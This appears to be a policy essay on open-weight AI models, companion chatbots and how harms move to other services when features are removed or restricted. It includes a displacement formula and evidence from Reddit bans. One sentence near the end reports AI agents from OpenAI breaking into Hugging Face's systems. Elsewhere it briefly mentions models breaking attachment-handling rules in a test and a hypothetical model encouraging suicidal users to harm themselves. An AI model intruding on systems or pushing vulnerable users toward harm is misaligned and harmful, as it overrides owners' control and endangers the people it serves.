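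Open-weight models are also only slightly less capable than closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly longer than in October 2025. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it closer to eight months. On cyberattack skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October 2026.

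The gap between open-weight and closed models hardly matters for companionship. The UK trial of relationship-seeking AI used an open-weight model from 2024, and it was capable enough that people felt sad when the conversations ended.

### Harms that remain

Making a sexualised image of a real person takes only a photograph and an image generator. X could restrict Grok's public replies because it ran the service that produced them, but nobody can restrict a generator running on a teenager's laptop. Social networks can still remove the image and courts can punish whoever shares it, but these measures limit how many people see the image and don't prevent someone from making it.

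A child who wants an unrestricted AI companion is more likely to find a small company's website than to install an open-weight model. This helps regulators, because they can contact the company that runs the site.

Automated attacks are the third concern. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on November 24, 2026, reports "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. The agency says attackers are combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers of closed ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency adds that the attackers are exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that their activity is noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all of it.

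This is an aggregate harm because attackers can afford many more attacks, even though each one is no more sophisticated than before. In AISI's tests, one open model cost about $1.19 per attempt at a simulated company network, while the closed models in the comparison cost about $85. The open model got less far, but an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

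### A formula for displacement

When a company removes a feature, some users stop and others move to another service, which is called *displacement*. Let *m* be the share who move, and *r* the harm the new service does to them compared with the old one. If everyone else stops, then as a share of the original harm:

harm left = m × r

If 30% of users move to a service that is twice as harmful, 60% of the harm remains. If 50% move, the removal doesn't reduce total harm, and if more than 50% move, it increases it. The break-even share of users is 1 ÷ r, where r is how many times as harmful the new service is as the original.

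The EUDAIMONIA test of how chatbots handle attachment gives a rough clue to r. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen broke the test's rules in around 60% of checks, compared with 19% for GPT-6-Astra. If harm rose in proportion, r would be about 3 for someone who switched from GPT-6-Astra to one of them, and a removal would backfire once more than a third of users moved. But the test counts broken rules, not injuries, and r also depends on how many hours people spend on the new service.

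The formula can badly underestimate the remaining harm if the most vulnerable users are the most likely to move. In the earlier example of a million teenagers with an embedded chatbot, 5% of the casual users and 60% of the attached ones moved to a service twice as risky. Only 10.5% of all users moved, and using that figure for m suggests that 21% of the harm remained. But the users who moved had accounted for 43% of the original harm, so m should be 43%, which gives the true figure of 86%.

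A company that restricts a feature without removing it can use a longer version, in which c is the cut in harm among people who stay:

harm left = (1 − m) × (1 − c) + m × r

Suppose a restriction halves the harm among users who stay and drives only 5% to the service that is twice as harmful. Then 57.5% of the original harm remains, slightly less than the 60% that remained when complete removal drove away 30%.

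### What happened after social media bans

The best evidence on m comes from online communities that left Reddit, a site that hosts discussion forums. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two of them to websites that their members had set up. One was for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who blame women or their own looks for their lack of a partner.

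| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Daily posts | Down 55% | Down 73% |
| Daily posts per active user | Up 31% | Up 123% |
| Share of toxic posts, among those mentioning the group's favourite targets | Up 42% at first, then falling | No significant change |

If harm is measured by the number of toxic posts, about 64% of the Trump forum's harm remained at first, because the forum kept 45% of its posts and each was up to 1.42 times as likely to be toxic. For the incel forum, about 27% remained. Neither move came close to cancelling the benefit of Reddit's action.

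Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across the sites and found that the people who moved had already been unusually active before the bans. On average, they posted less after moving, so the rise in posts per user does not show that the bans made committed users more active.

*The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) presents data on 25 actions that Reddit or its moderators took between 2015 and 2023. Activity fell after nearly all of them. In two cases, the researchers could follow members to Voat, a rival site with looser rules. The 991 matched members of r/fatpeoplehate posted 111,751 comments in the three months before the ban and 39,427 in the three months after it. For 533 members of r/greatawakening, a conspiracy forum, the count fell from 56,780 to 16,344.

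The second case allows a rough estimate of m. The 533 who moved were about 12% of the forum's 4,550 regular commenters, but they had written 17% of its comments. After the move, they wrote only 5% as many comments as the whole forum had written before. The true share who moved is probably higher, since people may have changed their usernames or gone to other sites. Part of the fall in comments would also have happened without a ban, because the data include only people who had recently been active, and some of them would have lost interest anyway.

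### Missing evidence about chatbots

No chatbot company appears to have published a value for m, and the Reddit figures may not apply to chatbots. A person can move to a new AI companion alone, whereas a new forum is of little use until other members arrive. But forum leaders organised the Reddit moves and told members where to go, while companion users may have to find a new service themselves.

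Users who leave one companion app have many alternatives. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found 79 apps on Google's store that people could use for companionship, each with at least a million downloads. They also studied 30 occasions on which a company changed or ended a companion, and found more language expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts on Reddit immediately afterwards. They did not measure where people went, but they describe earlier research on 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, who often tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

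Users' online posts offer further evidence. *Technically Love* (2026) found Reddit users complaining about companion apps' filters and asking for alternatives, some of them in a forum called CharacterAIrunaways. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some teenagers left Character.AI because they thought it too censored. But the most common reason for wanting to cut down was realising how much the app had harmed them, and others gradually stopped using it as they made friends. Those teenagers may not have switched to another app. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user quit a platform that had asked for a face check because they feared being hacked or identified, which suggests that age checks can drive away even people who would pass them.

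The fall in closed models' share of roleplay on OpenRouter is also consistent with displacement, but new users or cheaper open models could equally explain it. To test this, OpenRouter could, with users' consent, track accounts that used a closed model for roleplay and count how many switched to an open one within a month after that model's developer tightened its rules. The count would miss anyone who left OpenRouter altogether, but it would give a first estimate of m.

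### App stores, search engines and other gatekeepers

When a service ignores the rules, a government can turn to the companies it depends on.

| Gatekeeper | What it can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Remove an app, or check ages before a download | Websites |
| Search engine | Hide a service from search results | Links that people share |
| Model download site | Refuse to distribute a model made for abuse | Copies that people already have |
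| Payment firm | Stop a service from collecting subscriptions | Free services |
| Cloud provider | Shut down the computers a service rents | Other providers and home computers |

A week before Australia's age rules for chatbots took effect in March 2026, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, said it could act against "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores". Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Nine had introduced or announced age checks, and 11 had filters for everyone or planned to block Australians. The other 30 had taken no visible steps. Large companies were mostly preparing to comply, but three-quarters of the companion chatbots had no filter or age check in place or planned. The review came before the deadline, so some products may have complied later.

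A service can also leave the country, as Chub AI did. HammerAI told Reuters that it would block Australians too, at least initially. eSafety counts Chub AI's withdrawal as a positive development, and it does make the site harder to reach for children who would have found it by chance. But anyone who returns through a VPN gets the same product as before, so r is 1 for them. Australia has also lost the chance to press the company to improve.

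Websites rarely try to stop visitors from using VPNs to avoid age checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites in Europe and found only one that appeared to detect VPNs. Two others checked visitors' ages regardless of their apparent location. Checking everyone is harder to evade, but it applies one country's law to visitors from other countries.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns governments against restricting the tools people use to get around age checks. Employees routinely use VPNs to reach their employers' systems, and a proposed Californian law on age checks would cover every operating system, including free ones such as Linux. Enforcing such rules might tempt governments to stop people from installing the software they choose, which seems a serious restriction to impose to close a gap in a chatbot's age check.

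Pressure on app stores and payment firms is easier to justify, because it affects small companies that sell to the public and not people running models on their own computers. But a payment firm that wants to avoid trouble may also drop lawful adult services, whose owners may have nobody to appeal to. A regulator should therefore name the service and the rule it broke, and let the service contest the order before app stores or payment firms act on it.

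### The case for open weights

The features that make open-weight models hard to control also protect their users. Someone who tells a model on their own computer about their depression leaves no record on a company's servers, and nobody can withdraw that model. Do and colleagues studied 30 disruptions to AI companions, all of which began with a company's decision. A person with their own copy of the model would have kept their companion.

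Open-weight models help researchers too. Some of the best evidence about the risks of companion AI comes from the Oxford and AISI team, who could adjust a model's friendliness only because they had its parameters. Open models also let countries and small firms avoid depending on a few companies' prices and rules.

The main dispute is over how much harm these models enable beyond what people could already do. On cyberattacks, the NCSC says the hacking tools give a typical attacker no new capability. It also names illegal resellers as another source of AI, so attackers would have had some access without open models. But it says the tools make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The extra harm may therefore be large when measured by the total number of attacks, even if it is small when measured by new abilities alone.

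Defenders also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that this is overstated because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The hospital's slowness is the stronger argument for delay, since even four months would give it time to fix known weaknesses, if it used that time to do so.

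A developer that intends to publish a model's parameters could first offer the model only through its own servers for a few months, with accounts and monitoring, and publish the parameters once it has seen how people use the model. If the model turned out to encourage suicidal users to harm themselves, the developer could still fix it before anyone else had a copy. Researchers and privacy-minded users would have to wait, but they would still get the parameters.
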